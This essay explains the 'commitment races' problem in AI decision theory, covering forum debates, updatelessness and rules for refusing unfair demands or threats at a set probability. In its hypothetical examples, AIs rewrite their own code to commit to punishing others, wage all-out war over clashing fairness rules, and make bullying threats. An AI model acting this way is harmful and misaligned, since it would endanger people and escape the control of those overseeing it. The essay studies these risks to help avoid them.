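Dai had started the exchange with a puzzle that uses the same prisoner's dilemma. A host has built two AI players that follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An agent following this theory takes into account that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision. A contestant designs a third player, and the first two read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play once, without telling them whom they face.

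Suppose the contestant submits a player that always defects. The two timeless players know that they will decide alike. If they cooperate, each has an even chance of meeting the other and getting 5 or meeting the defector and getting 0, for an average of 2.5. If they defect, they get 1. So they cooperate, and the defector gets 6 whenever it plays. If the contestant had submitted a third timeless player instead, all three would have cooperated, and the contestant's player would have got only 5.

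Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the two timeless players instead defected whenever they found that the contestant had submitted a defector. A defector would then get 1 and a timeless player would get 5, so the contestant would submit a timeless player. This is a threat like Alice's, because punishing a contestant who submits a defector anyway would reduce the timeless players' own payoff from 2.5 to 1. The threat works only if the contestant foresees it and adapts, and Yudkowsky said that who acts first in such cases was an open problem.

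Dai called the general pattern "stupid winners". An agent that can't simulate its opponent seems to get the advantage of going first if the opponent knows this. Yudkowsky objected that more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent, because the agent could always act as it would have without them. Dai answered that a clever agent can't easily act like a simple one. Opponents who reason the same way may also decide to think less, and an opponent too weak to simulate the clever agent has little reason to trust it.

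Yudkowsky also argued that if both agents want to come first in the logical order, this is strong evidence that neither will. This seems right for two identical agents, because they can't both get the other to adapt. But it doesn't settle what they do instead. One suggestion was that they choose at random, as in a game with simultaneous moves, though in Chicken they would then still crash a quarter of the time. The symmetry argument also doesn't help in Dai's original case, where one agent can predict and the other can't.

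Yudkowsky already held the view he later applied to the Baron and the Countess, that agents should respond to offers but not to most threats. As an extreme case, he imagined an opponent who commits in advance to destroy the universe, including itself, unless it receives a ransom, and who also commits to ignore the target's decision. He thought the target should have resolved in advance to refuse to pay, even though both would die, but should still accept a trade of silver for gold that benefits both sides.

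This uses the same strategy as the mayor's hypnosis with far more at stake, and it has the same weakness against an opponent whose policy already ignores refusals. Yudkowsky called the subject very dangerous territory and said it included much that he would not try in real life.

### Why each agent wants to commit too early

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) turned these worries into a general argument about AI systems that can change their own code. The argument concerns "consequentialists" in the narrow sense of agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone has deliberately made refusing disastrous, it chooses the best option left, just as it would if the situation had arisen by chance.

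Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up and so give in to credible threats. Reputation often restrains both habits. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over his lunch money if paying today means paying every day. But reputation no longer protects the agent if the stakes are high enough or it doesn't expect others to learn what it did. Kokotajlo adds that even repeated games can have equilibria in which one player dominates the other.

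Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. "First" here refers to the order of steps in the agents' reasoning rather than to clock time. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and at any point it gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. It therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks much about the others and before they finish thinking about it.

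All the agents would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing sum or passing it on. Both gain if they keep passing for a while, but each wants to take the money just before the other does, so by backward induction the first player takes it at once. In a commitment race, agents that move early bind themselves while they still know little. They may also do so without knowing about each other and lock in a disaster.

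### Two AIs with different ideas of fairness

Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

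Both solutions are well-known rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. John Nash's 1950 solution selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any acceptable agreement.

Suppose the two AIs must divide 100 units of energy and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50. If A gets x units, where x is at least 50, B gets 100 − x.

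- Under the Nash solution, the product x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50 and falls as A's share rises. Giving A less than 50 also lowers the product, because B can't use the extra. Each AI therefore gets 50.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the most A could gain is 100 and the most B could gain is 50, so A should get twice as much as B. Setting x = 2(100 − x) gives A about 67 units and B about 33.

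Each rule has a reasonable defence. If B could use all 100 units, both rules would give an equal split. B's limited capacity removes only the divisions in which B uses more than half. This doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because none of those divisions was the solution, but it does under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because the most B could get has halved.

| A's idea of fairness | B's idea of fairness | A demands | B demands | Result |
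|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 | 50 | Agreement |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | Agreement |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 33 | Agreement, with 17 units left over |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 67 | 50 | War |

A difference in principles causes war only when each AI holds the principle that favours it. In the last row, the demands exceed the total by 17 units. A would rather have taken 50 units than fight, and B would rather have taken 33, but each has committed to treating the other's demand as an attack. An agent that chooses its principle of fairness early, while it can guess which one will favour it, is more likely to end up in this situation than one that chooses at random.

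### Objections to the argument

*The Commitment Races problem* also considers three objections. The most natural one is that highly intelligent AIs wouldn't make such foolish commitments, since even people can see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes AIs to commit before they become that intelligent. At that point they might be less wise than people in some relevant way, or they might avoid the mistakes people can foresee but make other mistakes.

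Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can make a drastic commitment by altering its code, which no person can do, and that such a commitment may be easier for others to verify. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain AIs less, partly because their threats could be more devastating. And people still make brutal threats, especially where no government can stop them. Reiter's finding that governments avoid binding themselves may not apply to AIs either, because an AI in a commitment race gains by committing before it has considered what it might regret.

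The last objection is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now before the others do" would fall for many other urgent arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

He described his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and he offered no model of how often such races end badly. Much of the argument depends on the narrow sense of "consequentialist". In a later discussion, he pointed out that bullying works only if most of the agents a bully meets will give in. If many have defences against exploitation, which they might get from evolution, culture or learning, the bully mostly wastes resources and starts fights. An agent that understands the race therefore has a reason to stop being a consequentialist in this narrow sense.

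Another participant answered that would-be exploiters might reason the same way, bind themselves never to compromise for fear of losing bargaining power, and then punish even those who will never give in. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited but can still suffer a great deal. He remained fairly optimistic and compared the situation to kidnapping. Most people would probably pay to free someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to establish similar norms, but he still treated the problem as one of his main priorities. Yudkowsky later responded to Kokotajlo with a rule for refusing unfair demands at a set probability.

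### Whether updateless agents escape the race

Kokotajlo recalled once resolving to be "updateless" from then on, and later being glad he couldn't really bind himself to it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

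An updateless agent seems able to ignore threats without a hypnotist's help, like the rational agent in the discussion of Armstrong's Baron and Countess who acts as if she had committed earlier. But Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, so agents can also race to become updateless.

Martín Soto made the fuller case in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a February 2024 forum post. Suppose an updateless driver must choose a policy for Chicken before learning anything about the other driver. The policy can be to go straight no matter what, or to watch the other driver and swerve if necessary. Assume the other driver will either go straight for certain or discover the first driver's policy and respond in its own interest.

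A driver who watches gets 1 in both cases, because an opponent who discovers that the driver will swerve goes straight. A driver who always goes straight gets 0 against an opponent who is certain to go straight and 4 against one who will adapt. Always going straight is therefore better if the driver thinks the chance of meeting an adaptable opponent is above 25%. If two updateless drivers both start with an estimate of 50%, each expects 2 from always going straight and only 1 from watching, so both go straight and crash.

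The outcome therefore depends on the driver's initial estimate, or prior, and on when the driver stops thinking and fixes its policy. With further thought, it might realise that the other driver is reasoning in the same way, which makes an estimate of 50% far too high. But if it changes its choice because of this, the other driver can exploit its adaptability. Soto notes that even thinking about the incentives in a game is a crude way of simulating the other player. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

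Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn. An updateless agent responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. He allowed an exception for when another agent punishes it for knowing something, but thought the punisher would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that describing updateless agents as scared of information was a caricature. He was arguing about which information should affect their actions. The two drivers, for example, don't have to avoid learning anything. A minute before the crash, each can find out exactly what the other will do, and each will still go straight because that was the best policy by its prior. Yudkowsky's reply removes the reason to avoid information, but it doesn't make the two drivers' policies compatible.

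To avoid the crash, agents would need similar enough priors or some other way to coordinate, and Soto knew of no convincing argument that highly advanced AIs would have either. Greater intelligence may not be enough. A Go program that improves finds it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto thought it unlikely that most such AIs would coordinate easily and avoid commitment races, but he thought there were practical ways to help, such as teaching an early AI about safe Pareto improvements before it commits to anything.

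One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent learns freely from its own calculations but remains updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to think less, and it could still pay after the coin lands heads. But if it calculates that the other driver will go straight, it has to accept this as a fact and swerve. If every agent worked this way, none would gain by stopping its calculations early. A single agent that worked differently could win 4 against each of the others, and Soto doubted that everyone would give up this advantage. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind.

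*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, suggested that agents could avoid simulating each other until they had committed. It now opens with a warning that its argument may have a fatal flaw, and no longer claims that refusing to simulate is enough. The remaining hope is only to stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Refusing to simulate protects an agent from being influenced by the other's commitment. But if both refuse, they can still make incompatible commitments, like two drivers in a game of chicken who each throw away the steering wheel without seeing the other do it.

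### Changing a prior that left something out

An early commitment can also go wrong because the agent hadn't thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a remedy. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of it from the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions still allow, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps its original policy.

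In one version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly. She gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor acts in his own interest, so he swerves if she will always go straight and goes straight if she will swerve. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever she does.

If he is crazy with probability c, always going straight is worth −10c to Alice on average. Swerving when he goes straight is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then go straight. So she should be willing to swerve if c is above 10%.

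Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to always go straight and is sure the predictor will swerve, but he goes straight. This makes her realise that crazy predictors might exist. If she decides she should have given them a 20% probability from the start, an open-minded Alice swerves and loses 1, while a closed-minded Alice still goes straight. If 20% of predictors really are crazy, the closed-minded policy loses 2 on average, twice as much as the open-minded one.

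Alice changes only the prior, and uses it to judge her whole policy. She doesn't conclude that this particular driver is probably crazy. If she had settled on a prior of 5% instead of 20%, she would have gone straight even with a car coming towards her.

Open-mindedness lets a normal predictor exploit Alice. He can foresee that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, so he gives her the idea by going straight. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always follow the best policy under the revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy, since Alice would have chosen to swerve if she had known about crazy drivers from the beginning.

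Kokotajlo objected that this brings the race back in another form, because agents could behave in extreme ways to make others revise their priors and give in. One of the proposal's three authors replied that such behaviour can only make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo was not satisfied, because a victim who gives in to an ordinary threat might also have wanted to give in if they had known from the start that the threat was coming. He still found it plausible that the proposal helps somewhat, since it may be harder to change what someone thinks their prior should have been than to change what they believe now.

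A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* made the simpler objection that any way of revoking a commitment makes it less valuable in a race to commit first. This is true when an opponent can trigger the revocation, as the normal predictor does with Alice. But an irrevocable commitment is also worth less than it seems if its owner made it without thinking of opponents who would ignore it.

The proposal is still more an aim than a finished theory. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who defended the proposal in August 2024, last edited the entry in May 2026. It is still unclear how an agent should choose its revised prior. Uncertainty about mathematics is also a difficulty, since the agent may have to work out what it would have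 believed before seeing a proof.

Macé and colleagues also leave open when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded permanently. One possible reason is that other agents can predict a fixed policy more easily, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. An agent that expected this would again have a reason to stop revising its prior before the others did.

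## Refusing unfair demands with a set probability

Yudkowsky thought commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Replying to Kokotajlo, he used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose he proposes a split of $10 and demands $6 for himself, while she considers $5 each fair. A flexible player would accept, since $4 is better than nothing, but anyone who knew this would demand $9 or more. If she always refused unfair demands, he would have no reason to make one, but they would lose the whole $10 whenever he made one anyway. Yudkowsky suggests that she instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, when he could have had $5 for certain by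 asking for it.

In general, if a demand d is above the fair share f, she accepts it with a probability just under f/d. The table shows the results at a probability of exactly f/d.

| He demands | Highest chance that she accepts | He expects | She expects | Average loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
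| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Her chance of accepting should fall further below the limit as the demand rises, so that the proposer expects less from demanding more. If she accepts $6 with probability 82%, $8 with 60% and $9 with 52%, the proposer expects $4.92, $4.80 and $4.68.

The proposer gains nothing by committing earlier, because the responder's chance of accepting depends only on how much he demands. Even if he committed years ago to demanding $8, she accepts at most five times in eight. She doesn't choose her best response to his commitment, as a driver does when she swerves for an opponent who has no steering wheel, so he has only given up his chance to ask for $5.

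A person facing an unfair demand refuses just often enough to remove the other side's gain from making it, and doesn't try to hurt them beyond that. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not at war with anyone who demanded $6 instead of $5. In one of his stories, children learn the rule while dividing sweets, and they also learn that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

The rule is still a kind of commitment to refuse. Once he has demanded $8, she would get $2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so by backward induction she should accept. For the rule to work, she has to be someone who will sometimes refuse anyway, and he has to know that.

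### Giving in to threats some of the time

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). The target works out what the other side would get from a fair outcome, then gives in just rarely enough to make the threat worth less than that. If n is what the other side gets after a refusal, the chance of giving in must be below

(f − n)/(d − n).

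In the ultimatum game n is zero, so this is the same as f/d.

Samin uses a version of Chicken in which winning is worth 5, swerving alone is worth −1 and a crash is worth −100 to each driver. He takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss over who swerves, which is worth 2 to each. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve up to 97% of the time without giving the committed driver more than 2 on average. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, where both drivers can swerve and get 3 each, the limit is 75%. At that limit, the committed driver expects 3, the same as if both had swerved. The other driver expects 0.75, and they crash in a quarter of games.

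In a blackmail case, the fair outcome is no blackmail, which is worth 0 to the blackmailer. If he gains g when the target complies and loses c when he carries out the threat, the limit becomes c/(g + c). The last column of this table shows the target's average loss if a blackmailer threatens her despite her policy.

| Target | Blackmailer's gain if she complies | His loss if she refuses | Highest chance of giving in | Her average loss if he threatens anyway |
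|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 20 | 1 | 1/21 (5%) | 95.7 |
| Mayor, if exposing her cost the boss more | 20 | 20 | 1/2 (50%) | 55 |
| Countess | 10 | 100 | 10/11 (91%) | 18.2 |

The mayor must refuse almost every time because the boss loses so little by exposing her. The Countess can usually pay because even a small chance of refusal deters the Baron. These are the same 5% and 91% that determined whether the boss and the Baron would gain by counter-committing when their message might arrive too late.

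The mayor's policy is therefore hardly gentler than total refusal. Paying every time would be better for her than either policy if the chance that the boss will press on regardless is above about 10%. That limit rises to 18% if the boss loses 20 by exposing her. The Countess's limit is 55%.

These calculations require the target to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about this to refuse outright.

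### Proposers who can come back

The rule also depends on refusals being final. Suppose the proposer demands $9 and, if the responder refuses, returns with a fair offer of $5 each. If she accepts the first demand 5/9 of the time and the fair offer otherwise, he expects 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 = $7.22 and she expects $2.78. Since he now gets $5 even if she refuses, any chance of her accepting the $9 demand makes it worth trying, so she has to refuse it every time.

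A commenter raised a version of this problem under Samin's post. Samin suggested rejecting and countering each offer until the other side makes its final one, then applying the rule only to that offer. The commenter was not convinced. People sometimes return with a better offer because their alternative fell through or because they learned something about the value of the goods. A target who refuses to reopen talks loses these deals, but one who reopens them can't always tell whether the better offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

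A proposer's other opportunities have a similar effect. Yudkowsky (2013) warned in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that refusing someone has to leave them worse off even counting what they can get elsewhere. If a proposer who demands $8 can get $2 from someone else after a refusal, the limit on the probability of accepting falls from 62.5% to (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 50%.

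### Proposers who do not respond

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well. Someone who sometimes refuses $2 is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. But he was less sure about the AIs that people will build. Under standard accounts of rationality, a rational agent chooses its best response. An AI could learn this habit early because it works well in many situations, then enter a commitment race before dropping it.

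Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, made a stronger objection. It was he who had answered Kokotajlo that exploiters might bind themselves for the same reason as their targets. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) considers a "Fair Policy" of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that the policy solves the problem only if almost every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to it.

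He doubts that all agents will adopt it. Two agents may accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a method that worked well against one group may fail against another.

The target also can't be confident that the proposer will respond to her policy. He may ignore her commitment for the same reason she ignores his, which is to avoid being exploited. If he expects most people to give in to an unconditional demand, he may make one without finding out what she would do.

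The rule's leniency makes this gamble more attractive. Suppose some people always give in, the rest accept a demand for $8 with probability 60%, and the proposer can't tell which kind he faces. If he asks for $5, everyone accepts. If he asks for $8, he gets $8 from the first group and an average of $4.80 from the second. Asking for $8 is therefore better for him if more than one person in 16 always gives in. If everyone else refused $8 outright, it would be better only if more than ten in 16 always gave in. A participant in the 2013 discussion had made the general point that penalties for unfair demands must be steep enough to outweigh the profit from a few exploitable people. But steeper penalties also make the target lose more when the proposer won't lower his demand.

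Kokotajlo replied that opponents can hurt an agent that never gives in but can't exploit it, because exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. DiGiovanni accepted this but thought it almost trivially true. The hard part is avoiding the harm too, since the mayor is still hurt if the boss exposes her and gains nothing.

DiGiovanni also disputed Yudkowsky's view that only foolish agents would behave this way. An agent might punish someone for no gain because it had committed to do so when the commitment looked worthwhile. He suspected that an agent would need unusually extreme values and little to lose to take such a risk, so these commitments might be rare. But he didn't know what an AI with goals unlike ours would prefer. He expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he didn't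 think Yudkowsky's argument established that they would avoid it.

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each learns what the other has done too late to respond. Yudkowsky's rule would still reduce the damage if one AI had built it into its successor. That successor would accept the other's 60% demand with a probability of up to 5/6 and expect up to a third of the resource, whereas two fixed demands always clash. But the AI that chose the fixed demand would do better against this successor than against one that also had a fixed demand.

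### From one game to a decision theory

Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it equally plausible that agents would keep trying to win commitment races with whatever tricks they could find, or would mix racing with trade and cooperation.

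Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't resolve a basic structural problem. He said he had described properties that a solution should have, and that these ruled out some proposals he considered naive, but that he had not derived a solution from first principles. A commenter later asked Samin whether anyone could derive his results mathematically. Another commenter recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem at a party about a year earlier.

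Kokotajlo replied to Dai that there might be no simple decision theory that does well against many different agents who can learn about each other and alter themselves. He suggested looking at messier methods. One is to have an agent choose by expected consequences but rule out any plan it recognises as letting itself be exploited. Its safety would depend on how well it recognised exploitation, because a clever opponent might find a scheme it missed. It might also reject harmless deals.

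Kokotajlo took some comfort from the fact that many cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate, and thought AIs could learn from them. Dai thought people were poor models because governments often negotiate with terrorists and many people give in to empty threats. AIs that learned from people might do the same, and they would also face threats unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at handling threats, but pointed out that society mostly functions anyway.

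### Telling a threat from an offer

To apply the rule, a target has to decide what outcome would be fair without the demand. For example, suppose crossing a neighbour's land is worth $10 to Bob. The neighbour asks for $8 and says he will lock the gate if Bob doesn't pay.

If Bob has no right to cross, the neighbour is offering him something worth $10. An equal split would give the neighbour $5, so Bob can accept the $8 demand with a probability of up to 5/8 (62.5%). If Bob already has a right of way, the neighbour is demanding the same $8 for something Bob should have for nothing. If locking the gate would then cost the neighbour $1 in legal trouble, Bob should pay with a probability of at most 1/9 (about 11%).

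What either side loses from a refusal isn't enough to identify a threat. A dealer might buy a vase only because he knows a collector needs it to complete a pair. He loses money if she won't pay his price, and she would rather he had left it in the shop. Most people would call this trade, even though it resembles blackmail.

One test is what the other side would do if it didn't expect the target to respond. A commenter on Samin's post gave the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. Once the payments stop, repossession is in the bank's interest, so the bank is only telling the owner what it would do anyway. Someone who applied the rule here and skipped some payments would lose the house. Samin agreed, provided nobody had deliberately given the bank this incentive.

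Criminal punishment is harder to classify. Samin thought punishment meant only to deter people wouldn't work on smarter agents. A commenter answered that the state has its own reason to punish, because punishing one offender discourages others. If that benefit is greater than the expense, the state isn't making a threat in the sense used here, and a defiant citizen still goes to prison.

A threatener can also disguise a threat as a fact of nature. Samin recommended treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. A commenter objected that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, which gives agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that he had meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. A driver should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody put there to make drivers swerve.

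This is the rule proposed for the Countess, and it has the same drawback, because the threatener has a strong incentive to hide where the boulder came from. Another commenter thought the target should treat whoever benefits from the boulder as the real opponent. Firms use a mild version of the threatener's tactic when they give customer service staff no authority to negotiate. The target then has to account for its uncertainty about who is behind the demand.

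### When both sides are honest

Even if neither side is trying to exploit the other, the rule can waste a large part of what they are dividing. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war when A demanded 67 of the 100 units of energy and B insisted on 50. If B follows the rule instead, it accepts A's demand about 75% of the time. On average, A gets about 50 units and B gets about 25, so they lose a quarter of the energy. This is much better than war, but B bears the whole loss, because A gets about what it would have got by asking for 50.

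In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to settle such disagreements without chance. Each side lists the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal gives the other side a little less than the one before, and the side making the list may lose even more. The two sides settle where their lists meet. Neither side gains by claiming that an unfair deal is fair, because each step the other side takes away from its own idea of fairness leaves the side making the claim worse off.

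In one of Yudkowsky's examples, A and B get 8 each if they fail to agree. A thinks that 12 each is fair, and B thinks that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. Yudkowsky suggested that A could safely accept a deal worth 10 to A and 11 to B. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed an alternative in which each player gets what the other thinks is fair for them, so A would get 11 and B would get 12.

| How they settle the disagreement | A gets | B gets | Lost from a total of 24 |
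|---|---|---|---|
| They fail to agree | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Yudkowsky's deal | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| A accepts B's demand with probability 80% | 10.4 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Armstrong's method | 11 | 12 | 1 |

Armstrong's method wastes the least, and neither player can increase his own payoff by changing his idea of fairness. But either player can reduce the other's payoff without reducing his own. If A claimed that only 9 was fair for B, B would get 9 and A would still get 11, so A could use that claim as a threat. Armstrong acknowledged that players could use blackmail when negotiating over improvements to the result. Under Yudkowsky's method, a player who exaggerates reduces his own payoff too, which gives him a reason not to.

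The children in Yudkowsky's story keep playing until they agree more closely on what is fair, so they refuse fewer offers. A commenter on Samin's post asked whether changing one's idea of fairness after many refusals would make one exploitable again. The commenter thought that without such changes, the waste in complicated real disputes could be almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in. Samin answered that children learning together might adjust, but that agents with alien values probably shouldn't, and certainly not towards an unequal standard. Two such agents could then keep wasting part of every deal indefinitely.

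DiGiovanni points out that one side may refuse to use a method like Yudkowsky's. He imagines an AI called Clippy, whose goals are alien to ours, bargaining with a well-intentioned AI called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a fight. If both adopt the method, Friendly knows that a disagreement will lead only to a poor deal, so it can safely demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to adopt it. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy adopted the method, but Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

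## Arrangements that limit the harm of clashing commitments

Clippy refused Yudkowsky's method because a less harmful clash would have let Friendly demand more. Any arrangement that makes clashes less harmful raises the same worry. For example, Myerson's two claimants, who each lost only 1 by fighting over an asset worth 99, fought about 98% of the time. An arrangement therefore has to keep people from becoming bolder when clashes do less harm, or give them a way out before a clash is final.

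### A waiting period before commitments bind

A contributor to an online forum proposed a protocol called Boomerang, in which a steering wheel comes back to the driver who threw it away. It needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records the time of every commitment and enforces these rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, which nobody can shorten.
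- Before the period ends, the owner sends in a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. Nobody can read the decision until the owner reveals it after the deadline, and the system then checks that it hasn't changed. Anyone who learns of it early may cancel the commitment.
- A decision may depend on another person's decision only if that person's commitment becomes binding earlier.

In the proposal's version of Chicken, a crash is worth −100 to each driver. Going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20 because the driver ends up in a shrubbery. The drivers meet after three minutes, and the waiting period is one minute.

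| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to going straight |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't yet seen this and commits to going straight too |
| 0:53 | Bob sends a sealed decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment |
| 0:55 | Alice sends a sealed decision to keep hers |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The two waiting periods end |
| 1:04 and 1:07 | Bob and then Alice reveal their decisions, so her commitment binds and his lapses |

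Without the waiting period they would have crashed. With it, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20.

A right to withdraw could move the race to the end of the waiting period, with each driver trying to decide last. The sealed decisions are meant to prevent this. If Alice showed Bob that she had decided not to withdraw, he could cancel her commitment. Neither driver gains by waiting for the other's decision, because neither can read it in time, so the order in which the decisions arrive doesn't matter. Sending a decision immediately might still seem to hint that the driver won't withdraw, so the proposal also suggests accepting no decisions during the first part of the waiting period.

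The seal also gives Bob a good reason to make his decision conditional rather than refuse outright to withdraw. If Alice withdraws, he gets 10 either way. If she doesn't, he gets −20 with the condition and −100 without it. Refusing outright could help him only by scaring her into withdrawing, but she can't see that he has refused.

The drivers can use the remaining time to find something better. At 0:37, Bob could offer to stop if Alice does, to declare publicly that she is the tougher driver, and to pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. An extra rule lets her base her decision on this later offer if he permits it. She might reject the offer, hoping for a better one, so the proposal suggests a deadline for offers to keep them from haggling until it is too late.

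Boomerang doesn't remove the race at the start. Alice's one-second lead is worth 30 to her, since the drivers would otherwise have swapped places, and on a blockchain like Ethereum both would be willing to pay for the earlier position. The more serious weakness is that someone can commit outside the system. A driver who throws away a real steering wheel doesn't have to wait for anything. Alice could also announce her decision and pay a reliable agent to seal it and send it in for her. Bob would believe her, but because she wouldn't hold the key to the seal, nobody could cancel her commitment by proving what she had decided.

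Both drivers therefore have to use the system, and in practice nearly everyone they might deal with has to use it too. Participants could penalize commitments made outside it, but each would rather leave that burden to others. The best time to adopt the system is before anyone knows who would benefit from the race to commit first, because an agent that can already commit faster or more ruthlessly than others would lose that advantage by joining.

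### Punishing only the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way for agents without such a shared system to limit the damage when their demands overlap slightly.

Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. At first each takes half and loses a point, which leaves both with 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, and so on. The shares settle at 47%, since

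49 − ½ × (51 − 47) = 47.

They have lost 6% of the pie instead of all of it. In general, if each claims t%, each gets (200 − 3t)%, so the total loss is three times the overlap. Claims of 60% leave each agent with 20%, and claims of two-thirds leave them with nothing.

The additional half-point penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could safely claim 70%. It would get 70% from anyone who claimed only 30%, and it would keep 49% against someone who claimed 51%, the same as if it had claimed 49%. With the penalty, it keeps only 28% against someone who claims 51%, and the other agent keeps 9%.

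Even so, agents have more reason to gamble on a high claim when the punishment is limited than when it is total. When the claims add up to less than the whole pie, the proposal has each agent take just under half of the remainder, so an agent that claims 49% gets about 59% of the pie against an opponent that claims 30%. If all opponents claim either 30% or 51%, claiming 70% is worthwhile when more than about 66% of them claim 30%. If any overlap between claims destroyed the whole pie, that threshold would be about 82%.

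The post's author later found a possible flaw involving opponents who will never change their demands, described as "rocks with ultimatums". Suppose an agent adds an exception to its rule and gives in to opponents who became rocks before they could know about the exception. This saves the agent from pointless fights, and it shouldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who knew of it. So every agent has a reason to add the exception. But then the agents who do best are those who made themselves into rocks early, without knowing that it would work, and the race to commit may return.

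Before the author noticed this flaw, another participant had argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If greedy agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid it, others would come to suspect every rock and refuse it. When the author described the flaw, he thought this might be a better account than his own, but he had become less confident that commitment races end fairly.

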